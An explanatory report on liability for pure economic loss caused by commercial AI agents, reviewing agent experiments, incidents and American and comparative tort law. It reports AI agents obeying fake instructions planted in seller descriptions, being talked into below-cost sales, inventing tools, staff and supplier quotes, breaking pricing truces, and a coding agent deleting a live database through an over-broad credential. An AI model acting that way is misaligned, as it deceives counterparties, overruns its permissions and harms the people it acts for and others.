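# Who Bears Financial Losses Caused by AI Agents in Commerce

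## What can go wrong when an AI agent buys, sells or trades, and who is involved?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions, such as placing an order or agreeing terms, without a person approving each step. Businesses and consumers now use agents to buy, sell and negotiate for them. Sometimes an agent causes a financial loss without injuring anyone or damaging property, for example by ordering ten times too much stock or promising a customer a discount that the company does not offer. Tort law, which compensates people for wrongs other than broken contracts, often does not cover purely financial harm. Who bears the loss then depends mostly on contracts, the law on acting through others, payment rules and the terms that technology companies write for their customers. Practice is unsettled. Courtney Robinson of the financial-data company Akoya told an industry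 panel in June 2026 that liability for purchases a user never intended was "wide open" and a matter of negotiation between companies, as Kahn reported in *AI shopping agents are coming. No one is ready for them* (2026).

### What the agents do, and which ones are in use

An AI agent completes a task itself, whereas a chatbot produces text and a person decides what to do with it. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, gives the example of email: a chatbot helps with the wording, but an agent could read a colleague's message, write a reply and send it.

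The technical difference lies in tools. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), a discussion paper by lawyers, academics and officials whom Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority brought together, describes the core of an agent as a language model joined to tools. The model does the planning, and the tools are usually ordinary code that searches the web, updates a database or calls another company's system. The plan can differ from one run to the next, and the tool executes the call it receives, so a wrong quantity in the plan becomes a real order unless someone has built a limit into the tool.

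Trading firms have used programs that place orders by fixed rules for decades, and IMDA points out that software agents are not new. The newer agents take a loose instruction in ordinary language ("restock the blue mugs before Christmas") and choose the supplier, quantity and price themselves.

Consumer agents of this kind reached a mass market in the autumn of 2026. At the June panel, a consultant had said that shoppers could not yet easily get an agent to complete a purchase. On 8 September, Meta launched Muse in the United States. Muse books travel, fills in forms, negotiates and pays through Link, a service of the payment company Stripe (Constantin, *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, 2026). Six weeks later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told analysts that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent,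 that shopping was the most common use and that the average purchase was over $200. Meta had to ask Stripe to raise credit limits in the first week (Osmonbekov, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, 2026).

OpenAI launched its own personal agents, Dots, in the same month for subscribers paying $100 a month, and on 2 December opened them to those paying $20. Forlini (2026) writes in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that a Dot can browse the web, send emails and make purchases through the accounts its user connects, and names the startup Instinct as another competitor. OpenAI's business plans also include Dots, and ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, has them on by default, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*.

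The consumer agents have less freedom to spend money than the word "agent" suggests. Muse can keep comparing gifts after the user closes the app, but the user must approve each purchase separately at checkout, even if they have already connected the shop and saved a card, according to GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026). Users of Dots who pay through OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet also approve every purchase, though OpenAI expects them to delegate more over time, as Steele reported in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (2026).

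That approval matters legally because someone who saw the total and pressed the button will struggle to argue later that the agent bought without permission. The approval step protects the buyer much less against the agent choosing poorly among offers the buyer never saw. A business that sets up its own purchasing agent may well leave the step out, since having a person check every order removes much of the saving.

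### The parties

The **model developer** trains the language model, and the **provider** supplies the finished agent. Meta does both for its agent Muse, while a small software firm might rent a model from a larger company and sell a purchasing agent built on it. The **deployer** is the business or person the agent works for, usually called the **user** when that person is a consumer.

The **counterparty** is the person or firm with which the agent makes a deal, and it may have an agent of its own. Meta is working with Shopify and Walmart on a standard for dealings between consumers' agents and businesses' agents, according to Osmonbekov. A **platform** is the marketplace or shop software through which a deal passes, such as Shopify. Kitson (2026) wrote in *Meta’s Muse will soon be able to complete purchases for users* that Muse would soon place orders at stores that use Shopify.

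The **payment company** (a bank, a card network or a processor such as Stripe) moves the money, often with incomplete information. For example, a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) covers a conference where bankers discussed this problem. The last party is the **stranger**, someone who loses money because of the agent's actions and has no contract with the deployer or the provider.

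Model developers shape what an agent can do, as IMDA observes, but know little about how people will use it. Firms nearer the customer in this chain know how it is used but have less opportunity to change the model's basic behaviour.

An AI agent is not a legal person in Singapore or any other jurisdiction relevant here, and no court can order it to pay. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) makes the same point about American law. Every loss therefore falls on one of the people or companies involved with the agent.

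### Pure economic loss

Suppose an AI system runs a warehouse robot, and the robot knocks over a shelf. The shelf breaks a worker's arm and crushes goods that a customer had in storage. Tort law routinely deals with this kind of personal injury and property damage. The worker also loses two months' wages. Because this financial loss results from the broken arm, a court that compensates the injury will normally compensate the lost wages too.

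Now suppose that the system orders the wrong goods. Nobody is hurt and the goods are undamaged, but somebody has lost money. This is pure economic loss, meaning a loss of money that does not result from injury to the claimant or damage to the claimant's property. The loss can still be purely economic if someone else's property is damaged. For example, if the falling shelf wrecks a machine that belongs to the warehouse, and a firm that relied on the machine loses a week's sales, the firm's loss is purely economic because the firm did not own the machine.

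An agent that shops or trades acts through orders, messages and payments, so nearly any mistake it can make causes pure economic loss. These losses can be large enough to bankrupt a firm.

### What contract, tort and agency law do

*Contract law* enforces the promises that parties make to each other. A provider and a deployer can agree beforehand what the agent should do and who pays if it does something else, and the Singapore group regarded contracts as an effective way to divide such risks. But under the doctrine of privity, ordinarily only the parties to a contract can enforce it or owe anything under it, so a third party cannot rely on a promise that the provider made to the deployer.

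*Tort law* does not require a prior agreement. The most relevant tort here is negligence. A claimant must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care (a legal obligation to take reasonable care towards them) and breached it, that the breach caused the loss, and that the loss is provable and not too remote a consequence. Claims for pure economic loss often fail because the defendant owed no duty of care, under what American courts call the economic loss rule.

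*Agency law* applies when one person, the agent, acts for another, the principal. It determines when the agent's deals bind the principal and what the two owe each other, and both depend on the agent's authority. Riedl and Desai (2025) illustrate authority with an example in *AI Agents and the Law*. A principal tells an agent to send a document overnight, spend up to $100 and make sure it arrives by 10 a.m. The post costs $75 and a courier costs $95. An agent who reasonably thinks the post is unreliable may use the courier, because authority includes whatever the agent reasonably understands the task to require, even if the principal did not say so. An agent who spends $150 has exceeded that authority and owes the principal the extra $50.

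When the agent is software, there is nobody to collect the $50 from. An AI agent also does not fit the legal definition of an agent well, because that definition requires the agent to consent to act under the principal's control. Riedl and Desai use agency law as a guide to how AI agents ought to behave, but warn against treating software as the equivalent of a human agent.

### Four kinds of loss

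**A bad deal within the agent's authority.** In an example from Riedl and Desai, a user asks an agent for an item at less than $500. The agent finds it at $450 and at $425, and picks the $450 offer because the agent's provider has an arrangement with that seller. Riedl and Desai point out that a human agent who did this would breach the duty of loyalty. The user authorised the price, is $25 worse off and will probably never find out. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps them complete a sale. Such a fee gives a provider a reason to prefer sellers who pay it, though it is not evidence that Muse steers anybody. An agent without any conflict of interest can also get a poor deal by negotiating badly. In both cases the seller has done nothing wrong and the deal stands, so the user has at most a complaint against the provider.

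An agent can make a deal outside its authority by exceeding a spending limit, buying the wrong product, or buying when the user only asked for a comparison. The deployer will want to disown the deal, and the counterparty will want to hold the deployer to it. The limits of the agent's authority are often unclear because nobody lists them all. Riedl and Desai mention a shopping bot that paid $31.43, including taxes and fees, for a dozen eggs. Even at such a high price, a human shopper during a bird flu outbreak might also be unsure whether to buy the eggs or go home without them.

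The typical risk of agents that sell or answer customers is **a false statement that someone relies on**. Riedl and Desai cite an airline's chatbot that authorised a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. The person who believed the statement bears the loss first, even if they bought nothing from the deployer. For example, a supplier's agent may wrongly tell a builder that a part is out of stock, and the builder then pays more for it elsewhere.

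An AI agent can cause losses to people who never dealt with it and may not know it exists. For example, its order uses up a supplier's stock and the next customer pays more, or its burst of mistaken sell orders lowers the price for everyone else selling that morning. There is no natural limit to how many people can be affected.

### The retailer's 4,000 units

A single mistake can cause more than one kind of loss. For example, a retailer tells its purchasing agent to buy 400 units of a product at no more than $50 each, and the agent buys 4,000 at $48.

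The retailer needs only 400 of the 4,000 units ordered. By the time anyone notices the order, the other 3,600 sell for $30 each, $18 below the contract price, for a total loss of $64,800. The order has also used up the seller's stock. Another buyer, who would have paid the seller $48 each for 500 units, cannot wait and pays $58 each elsewhere, or $5,000 more in total. All the goods are sound, so both losses are purely economic.

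Who bears the $64,800 loss depends on the law. If the contract binds the retailer, the retailer owes $192,000 for the whole order and has to sell the surplus at a loss. If the contract does not bind the retailer beyond the 400 units it wanted, the seller is left with the other 3,600. If the seller also sells those for $30 each, it receives $64,800 less than the price it thought it had agreed. If the contract binds the retailer but the retailer can recover its loss from the company that supplied the agent, that company pays.

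| Legal outcome | Retailer | Seller | Provider | Other buyer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The contract binds the retailer, which recovers nothing from the provider | $64,800 | – | – | $5,000 |
| The contract does not bind the retailer for the surplus | – | $64,800 | – | $5,000 |
| The contract binds the retailer, which recovers in full from the provider | – | – | $64,800 | $5,000 |

The retailer may also recover only part of its loss. The total loss is the same even if everyone behaved sensibly. Here, the retailer's instruction was clear, the seller filled an order that looked genuine, and the provider may have tested the agent thoroughly. The Singapore group identified this situation, in which everyone took proper precautions and the agent still did something unexpected, as one of the questions that need further study.

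The other buyer's $5,000 loss stays with that buyer in every row. It has no contract with the retailer or the provider, and it never reached one with the seller. Whether the order for 4,000 units binds the retailer doesn't change the loss, because the buyer has already paid the higher price by then. Its only route to compensation is a tort claim for purely economic loss.

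## What mistakes have commercial AI agents made so far?

Agents have made real mistakes similar to the invented order for 4,000 units. Most of the evidence comes from experiments published since mid-2025. Some ran in simulated markets, where nobody could lose real money, and others in small office shops with real stock and customers. Reports from working businesses are fewer and vaguer, and the most detailed is about an agent that wrote software.

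### Spending too much

In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had language models bargain over real products, including electronics, cars and houses. The buyer's agent knew the list price and had a budget. The seller's agent also knew the wholesale cost, which the researchers had estimated with another model. Nine models played both roles against each other across 50 products and five budgets, with up to 30 rounds per negotiation. Buyers had instructions never to exceed the budget, and sellers never to sell below cost, but every model sometimes broke these instructions.

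| Model | Went over the budget as buyer | Went below cost as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.36% | 1.79% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.53% | 0.87% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.69% | 0.50% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.18% | 0.71% |
| o3 | 2.73% | 0.46% |
| o4-mini | 2.98% | 0.31% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 4.78% | 2.14% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.25% | 5.75% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.76% | 7.91% |

The test was deliberately hard. At the lowest budget, the buyer could spend only 80% of the seller's cost, so no price satisfied both sides' instructions and the agents should not have made a deal. No buyer overspent when its budget was at or above the list price. The percentages therefore probably overstate how often these models would overspend on ordinary shopping.

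The deployer that loses money in such a deal bears the loss. A spending limit in the payment tool would have blocked the payment regardless of what the model had agreed to in conversation, but the seller might still argue that the conversation had created a contract.

Some buyers also lost money without exceeding their budget. With a budget 20% above the list price, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5 and the two Qwen models sometimes paid more than the list price. Often the seller's agent had asked for the buyer's budget, the buyer's agent had revealed it, and the seller's agent had then raised the price towards it. For example, if a user wants a $500 phone and allows $600 to be safe, an agent that pays $550 loses the user $50. The user will find it hard to disown the deal because the budget permitted it.

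Even below the list price, agents bargained less when they had more to spend, and the average discount varied by nearly nine percentage points depending on the budget. A user can set a lower limit, but few people would guess that a high one makes the agent negotiate worse. The provider is better placed to fix this, for example by hiding the budget from the model and having ordinary code check the final price.

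### Taking the first offer

An agent that can contact hundreds of sellers should find better deals than a person who looks at three websites. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated market built mainly by Microsoft researchers. In the larger version, agents for 100 customers looked for a meal or a contractor among 300 businesses, each with its own agent. The customers' agents searched, exchanged messages with the businesses' agents, received priced offers and paid.

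The researchers scored each purchase by subtracting its price from its value to the customer, counting the value as zero if the order missed any requirement. They set the value of an order that met every requirement at twice the average price of the items. For example, a customer who values a suitable meal at $40 gains $22 if the agent buys it for $18, but loses $18 if the agent buys an $18 meal at a restaurant without the parking the customer asked for.

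When the researchers gave each agent the three businesses that matched best, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. With 100 search results instead of three, customers' total gains fell by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 (with its reasoning set to the minimum) and 65% for Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. All the models favoured the business that replied first, choosing its offer 60% to 100% of the time.

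Taking the first offer costs the customer nothing if later offers are no better, so those percentages don't measure financial losses. But Bansal and colleagues suspect that taking the first offer helps to explain the poor results with long lists, because an agent that contacts many unsuitable businesses is more likely to receive a bad offer first. If the agent accepts it, the customer overpays or gets the wrong thing, and a better business that replied a moment later loses a sale. A marketplace could remove the advantage of replying first by delivering all the offers together.

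### Manipulation by sellers

In another test, Bansal and colleagues gave some businesses descriptions that contained false awards, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors or fake instructions to the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these manipulations. GPT-4o and two small models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, did badly, and the fake instructions often diverted all their payments to the dishonest business.

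When a dishonest seller uses product descriptions to manipulate AI agents, customers and honest competitors lose. The seller is the obvious one to blame but may have disappeared by the time anyone complains. The marketplace could have checked the descriptions it published, and the agent's provider could have chosen a model that is harder to manipulate, though it might cost more to run.

### Shops that gave too much away

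Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted fixed pieces of text, but a customer who can keep talking to the agent is a harder test. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran such a test, *Project Vend*, with the safety-testing company Andon Labs. In the first phase, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money, and staff talked the agent into selling goods, notably tungsten cubes, far below cost.

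By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines run by AI agents in technology companies' offices, with total sales of over $14,000. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit, according to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). One agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, sold $50 of store credit for $1. A customer asked for $50,000 of credit at this rate, and the agent let them pay the $1,000 price out of the credit itself. It also accepted a $1 order for a Tesla Cybertruck. The agent calculated that the promotion had brought in $40 against costs of about $493,000. It later cancelled orders, so the shop avoided the expense and the customers did not get the discounted goods.

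The Anthropic shop did better in its second phase, when it used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later Sonnet 4.5, and weeks with a loss largely disappeared, according to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025). The newer models were part of the reason. The agent could also now see what each item had cost, had to research prices and delivery times before quoting, and could collect payment before ordering.

Anthropic also appointed a second agent as the shop's manager. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the manager approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. An employee had to intervene when the two agents were ready to lock in a price for onions to be bought in January, a kind of contract that American law has banned since 1958. Both agents ran on the same model and had many of the same weaknesses, so a business that uses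 one copy of a model to supervise another may be getting less supervision than it thinks.

In these shops, the deployer stood to lose money, and it could have prevented much of the damage by programming a minimum price into the sales software. The results may not apply to other shops. Anthropic's staff enjoyed trying to trick the agent, which most customers would not bother to do. But a person still had to approve the agent's purchases, so the experiment could not show how much the agent might have lost by buying on its own.

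### Invented facts

Andon Labs also found agents making things up. An agent using GPT-5 claimed to have a tool that filled Amazon shopping carts. The tool did not exist, but when an employee questioned the agent, it supplied a name and technical details for it. Another agent, using GPT-OSS-20B, invented a pricing team of four people and gave their names.

Those inventions were harmless, but some agents also gave customers false information about the status of special orders. A customer who relies on a false delivery date can lose money and usually can't check the date independently. The business can make the agent look up the order before answering. If it doesn't, it may have to compensate the customer, as Air Canada had to in *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024). Human review also helps. It stopped one of Andon's agents from emailing the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms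 for a customer who pretended to have $1 million.

### A weaker agent against a stronger one

An agent can follow every instruction and still lose money because the other side has a better agent. Zhu and colleagues compared deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, a strong negotiator in their test, with deals in which a weaker model took one side. Buyers with the weaker model paid 1% to 2% more, while sellers with it received 7% to 14% less. The average price was about $1.4 million, so houses dominate these percentages, and they may not hold for cheaper goods.

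Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested the same question with real people's belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received a $100 budget. Their agents traded for a week without asking anyone for approval. Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel but carried out the deals from only one. In that run, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, and the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In two of the other runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model.

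On average, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did and paid $2.45 less when buying. The median price was only $12. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $65. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference.

Participants did not notice the gap. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Nobody lost money this way, because Anthropic did not carry out the deals from the mixed runs. But a user in a real market could lose money without noticing, and so would have no reason to complain. The other side would gain every dollar the user lost. The provider could at least tell users which model is negotiating for them.

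### What newer models have fixed

The clearest view of progress comes from Vending-Bench 2, Andon Labs' simulation in which an agent runs a vending business for a year and deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and refund requests. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* explains that the score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into just over $8,000, and Gemini 3 Pro reached just under $5,500, according to Futurism. By August, Claude Opus 5 had averaged $11,182 in a version where several agents compete for the same customers, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

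The newer models have largely overcome the simplest weakness of 2025, failing to keep a small shop profitable, but they remain far from expert. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would earn about $63,000 in the single-agent version. There is less evidence on whether agents still accept the first offer, but Opus 4.5 did not always do so when selling. In Project Deal, it let several buyers bid up the price of a laboratory-grown ruby from $60 to $65.

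Some newer agents make more money partly by treating others worse. Claude Opus 5 invented quotes from rival suppliers to get lower prices, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It also broke 11 pricing truces with competing agents, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, and paid customers only $8.54 in refunds across six runs.

Newer models have not always been more honest than older ones. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported no deception by Claude Opus 4.8, which also earned less than its predecessors. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) described Claude Fable 5 as a step back towards the earlier, more deceptive models.

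The vending test rewards only profit, and a business could give its agent other instructions. But the change affects who bears the loss. The office shops of 2025 mostly lost their own deployers' money, so those deployers had a reason to step in. An agent that deceives a supplier makes money for its deployer, who may never check how.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking and payment software for car-rental firms. The founder, Jer Crane, wrote in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent had been doing a routine task on a test system and that it deleted the database and recent backups in nine seconds. The agent got past its intended limits by using an access credential with wider powers than PocketOS had realised.

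The next morning, rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Crane gave no figure for the loss. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* reports that PocketOS eventually recovered the data, but cautions that some details came from the agent's own explanation, which is not reliable evidence.

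Crane blamed Cursor for advertising protections that failed. He also blamed the hosting company, Railway, for letting a single command delete everything without confirmation and for storing backups with the data they were meant to protect. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, he gave the failures of these systems more weight than the model's decision. Many people online thought Crane himself was at fault, according to Baba Aissa's French report (2026), *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*.

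Both sides are partly right. A confirmation step at Railway, a working block at Cursor or a recent backup that PocketOS kept elsewhere would each have prevented most of the harm. The rental firms could do little to prevent it, and their customers could do nothing. The rental firms had a contract with PocketOS, but a traveller who lost a booking had no contract with PocketOS, Cursor or Railway, and so was a stranger in the sense used here.

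AI agents still delete data by accident, even with better models. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* (Antipov, 2026, in Russian) reports that in July 2026 Claude Opus 5 wiped a live database it had mistaken for a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that in September a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds.

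These were all coding agents, but an agent that manages stock or payments can have equally broad permissions. Andon Labs has put agents in charge of a shop in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm. ZenML's *Real-World AI Agent Deployment and Long-Horizon Behavioral Evaluation* (2026) lists poor long-term planning and susceptibility to manipulation among the problems. Older trading software, which followed fixed rules, caused expensive mistakes, including those at Knight Capital and in the Singapore case *Quoine v B2C2*.

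### How often agents make mistakes

Nobody knows how often commercial agents lose money, as there is no public register of such losses. The OECD's monitor and the AI Incident Database collect incidents that have already become public, largely through the press. The database's entry on PocketOS, for example, includes Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* (2026), an article prompted by Crane's own post. A founder may publish such a story to warn others, but a retailer whose agent bought too many mugs has good reason to keep quiet, and a shopper who overpaid by $25 may never find out.

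The experiments cannot fill this gap. An over-budget rate of 2% in a test with impossible budgets does not mean that 2% of real purchases go over budget. The models in the 2025 studies are now old, and many real deployments have approval steps or spending limits that the experiments left out. The experiments can also understate how often agents fail, because real sellers have more time and money than researchers to find out what fools an agent.

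Calculating a loss rate would require knowing how many purchases agents make, how many go wrong and how much each mistake costs. Meta's figures for Muse suggest that even a low rate could add up to large losses, but they do not show how many of the purchases were mistakes.

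## What is the economic loss rule?

The economic loss rule usually applies to negligence claims for purely economic loss, but American courts use that name for two different rules.

In its **broad form**, the economic loss rule bars anyone from recovering in tort for a purely economic loss caused by someone else's negligence. In its **narrow form**, it bars such claims only between people who have made or negotiated a contract with each other, and only when the negligence was in negotiating or performing that contract.

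An AI agent's burst of mistaken sell orders might lower the price for other people selling the same morning. The broad form of the rule bars their negligence claim against the agent's deployer outright. The narrow form does not apply, because they have no contract with the deployer. They must still persuade the court that the deployer owed them a duty of care, and they will often fail, but the court must then reject their claim for a reason other than the economic loss rule.

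Neither form affects a claim for breach of contract or protects a person who deliberately lies. According to *The Contractually Based Economic Loss Rule in Tort Law* (Geistfeld, 2016), most American courts limit the rule to contractual relationships, and only a minority state the broad form.

### The case for the narrow form

The name "economic loss rule" is fairly new. In *The Economic Loss Rule*, the law professor Ward Farnsworth counts fewer than thirty American cases that used it before 1985 and more than 5,000 over the next three decades. Courts had noticed that several older rules all stopped people from recovering money losses in tort, and some courts announced a general rule to cover them all.

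Farnsworth thinks this was a mistake. The general rule needed exceptions for negligent misstatements, for professionals such as lawyers and accountants, for "special relationships", for botched wills and for fishermen. Lawyers could tell a client that a state's courts disliked these claims, but not which ones the courts would still allow. He also objects that a broad rule creates a presumption against claims that none of the older rules covered, so a judge may dismiss a good claim without asking whether there is any reason to. Some states decided they had gone too far. In 2013, for example, Florida's Supreme Court limited its rule to cases about defective products.

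The narrow form has only one main exception, for clients who sue professionals. Farnsworth also thinks it is easier to defend, because the parties to a contract have had the chance to decide who bears which risk.

### Where the rule came from

Four groups of cases led courts to the general rule, and the best known concerns defective products. In *Seely v White Motor* (1965), a man bought a truck for his haulage business, and it bounced violently whenever he drove it. California's Supreme Court let him recover the price and his lost profits because the manufacturer had broken its warranty to him, but it refused him a claim in tort. The court reasoned that manufacturers must answer in tort for products that injure people, but that the buyer and the manufacturer should settle between themselves how well a truck suits a particular business. Farnsworth gives the example of a toaster. If it explodes,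 anyone it injures can sue in tort, but if it merely fails to toast, the buyer has to rely on the contract.

The United States Supreme Court took the same approach in *East River* (1986), where defective turbines made ships run at reduced capacity. The companies using the ships claimed repair costs and lost profits. The Court treated these as economic losses because the defect had damaged only the product itself, and it feared that contract law would otherwise "drown in a sea of tort". Geistfeld thinks the Court went too far, because some buyers spend money to protect themselves from a dangerous product, for example on medical tests, and their claims are about safety. His criticism would not help a retailer whose agent ordered the wrong mugs, since the order put nobody in danger.

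Courts treat **services** in much the same way. A removal man who drops a box on a customer's foot is liable in tort, even though he has also broken his contract. A builder who carelessly finishes a house late is liable only under the contract. The difference matters when the contract bars or limits the customer's claim. Farnsworth describes a seller who carelessly assures a house buyer that the septic tank works when it doesn't. If the buyer misses a short contractual deadline for complaints, allowing a tort claim would make that deadline pointless. For an AI agent, the equivalent term is often a liability cap in the provider's contract.

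Sometimes the careless person has a contract with someone other than the person who loses money. For example, a town hires a builder and then a consultant to inspect the work. The consultant wrongly reports that the work is poor, and the builder has to pay to redo it. The builder cannot sue the consultant, because the consultant inspected the work for the town, not for the builder to rely on. But an investor who relies on a careless audit may have a claim against the accountant if the accountant prepared it for investors to use.

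The last group involves financial losses that result from **injury to another person or damage to their property**. In *Robins Dry Dock v Flint* (1927), a dry dock damaged a steamship's propeller, and the people who had chartered the ship lost the use of it during the repairs. The Supreme Court rejected their claim because the ship belonged to someone else. Justice Holmes wrote that "the law does not spread its protection so far," a line that the Texas chief justice, Nathan Hecht, quotes in *LAN/STV v. Martin K. Eby Construction Company, Inc* (2014). Similarly, in *Rickards v Sun Oil* (1945), a New Jersey court rejected claims from businesses that lost customers when an accident closed a bridge.

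An accident in a city can cause far more of these losses. *532 Madison Avenue* (2001) arose from the partial collapse of a 39-storey office tower, which closed more than a dozen blocks of midtown Manhattan for several weeks. New York's highest court allowed claims only from people who had suffered personal injury or property damage. Shops that had only lost customers recovered nothing, as Justice Cuéllar (2019) recounts in *Southern California Gas Leak Cases*.

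### The Restatement

The American Law Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and academics that sums up the law made by American courts in books of numbered rules, called Restatements. Courts do not have to follow them but often do. Farnsworth drafted the volume on economic harm in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, which it completed in 2020, so his article is partly a defence of his own work. Three of its sections matter most here:

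- Under section 1, people have no general duty to avoid causing economic loss unintentionally. They owe such a duty only in particular situations that the law recognises.
- Section 3 is the narrow form of the economic loss rule. It rules out liability in tort for economic loss from negligence in the negotiation or performance of a contract between the parties.
- Section 7 covers the propeller and the bridge. A claimant cannot recover economic loss that results from an unintentional injury to another person or from unintentional damage to property in which the claimant has no ownership interest.

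Farnsworth writes that under Section 1, courts should have no presumption either way in a new situation and should ask whether there is a good reason to recognise a duty, although the section's wording closely resembles the broad form of the rule. Cuéllar cites the same section to support a general rule against recovery, with exceptions. AI agents will bring courts many situations that no earlier case covers, and in those a claimant starts from a worse position under Cuéllar's reading than under Farnsworth's.

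### How American states differ

The *LAN/STV* case shows how strictly Texas applies the rule. Dallas's transport authority hired LAN/STV to design a light rail line about a mile long, and hired Eby to build it for just under $25 million. Eby and LAN/STV had no contract with each other. Eby expected to change about 10% of the drawings, as on any project, but had to change 80%, and calculated that it lost nearly $14 million. It settled with the authority for $4.7 million and sued LAN/STV for negligent misrepresentation. A jury put the damages at $5 million and LAN/STV's share of the blame at 45%, so the trial court awarded Eby $2.25 million.

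The Texas Supreme Court threw out the entire award. Hecht wrote that Eby could have protected itself in its contract with the authority, and that the authority could have claimed against the designer. The Restatement would have allowed Eby's claim, because designers know that builders will rely on their plans when they bid. Hecht listed nine courts elsewhere that refuse such claims and eight that allow them. The decision covers only a main contractor that sues the owner's architect, as SCOTXblog points out in *The economic loss rule in Texas is more restrictive than the Restatement*. But a purchase by an AI agent can have the same structure. The seller has a contract with the deployer, and the deployer has one with the provider, but the seller and the provider have none with each other. A Texas court might well require the seller to seek its losses from the deployer instead of the provider.

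California's leading case between strangers came from a gas leak near Los Angeles that began in October 2015 and lasted four months. About 15,000 people had to leave their homes, and local businesses lost customers. The businesses sued the gas company on behalf of everyone trading within five miles of the leak, and California's Supreme Court rejected the claim. Justice Cuéllar could see no good reason to compensate a business 4.9 miles away and not one at 5.1 miles, or to leave out suppliers and employees who lived further off. He admitted the result was imperfect and called it the "least-worst rule".

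Only New Jersey clearly disagrees, according to Cuéllar. In *People Express* (1985), a railway fire closed an airport terminal for twelve hours, and the state's Supreme Court let an airline based there sue for its lost income. The court allowed such claims when the defendant could have identified in advance the members of the affected group, their approximate number and their likely losses. Courts in other states have mostly declined to follow the decision.

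Cuéllar left open whether the problem of where to draw the line might be different online, citing a Pennsylvania case about a data breach. An online marketplace often has an exact record of who bought what and when, so a court may find it easier to identify the people affected by an AI agent's faulty order than those affected by a gas leak. But a sales record doesn't show who would have bought the goods if the agent had not taken them.

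California applies a separate version of the rule to people who do have a contract. Justice Corrigan (2024) explains its limits in *Rattagan v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* Michael Rattagan, a lawyer in Buenos Aires, acted as the registered representative of two Uber subsidiaries. He alleged that Uber hid its plan to launch there in April 2016, even though it knew the authorities would consider the service illegal. Police raided his offices, and prosecutors later charged him with aggravated tax evasion.

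California's Supreme Court held that the economic loss rule applies to negligence but not to intentional wrongs such as fraud. A person can therefore sue for deliberate concealment during a contract, as long as the claim does not depend on the contract's duties and the concealment exposed the person to a risk that the parties could not reasonably have had in mind when they made the contract.

The distinction between negligence and fraud will be hard to apply to AI agents. In Andon Labs' simulation, Claude Opus 5 invented quotes from rival suppliers. A human buyer who did this would have intended to deceive, but a deployer who knew nothing about the quotes may only have been careless. In that case, the economic loss rule would apply to a supplier with a contract.

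### England, Singapore, Germany and France

England and Germany both recognise pure economic loss as a category and use it to deny liability, whereas France does not recognise it, according to Bussani, Palmer and Parisi in *The Comparative Law and Economics of Pure Economic Loss*. The differences between countries therefore do not follow the usual division between common law systems such as England's, which rely heavily on earlier cases, and civil law systems such as Germany's and France's, which start from a code.

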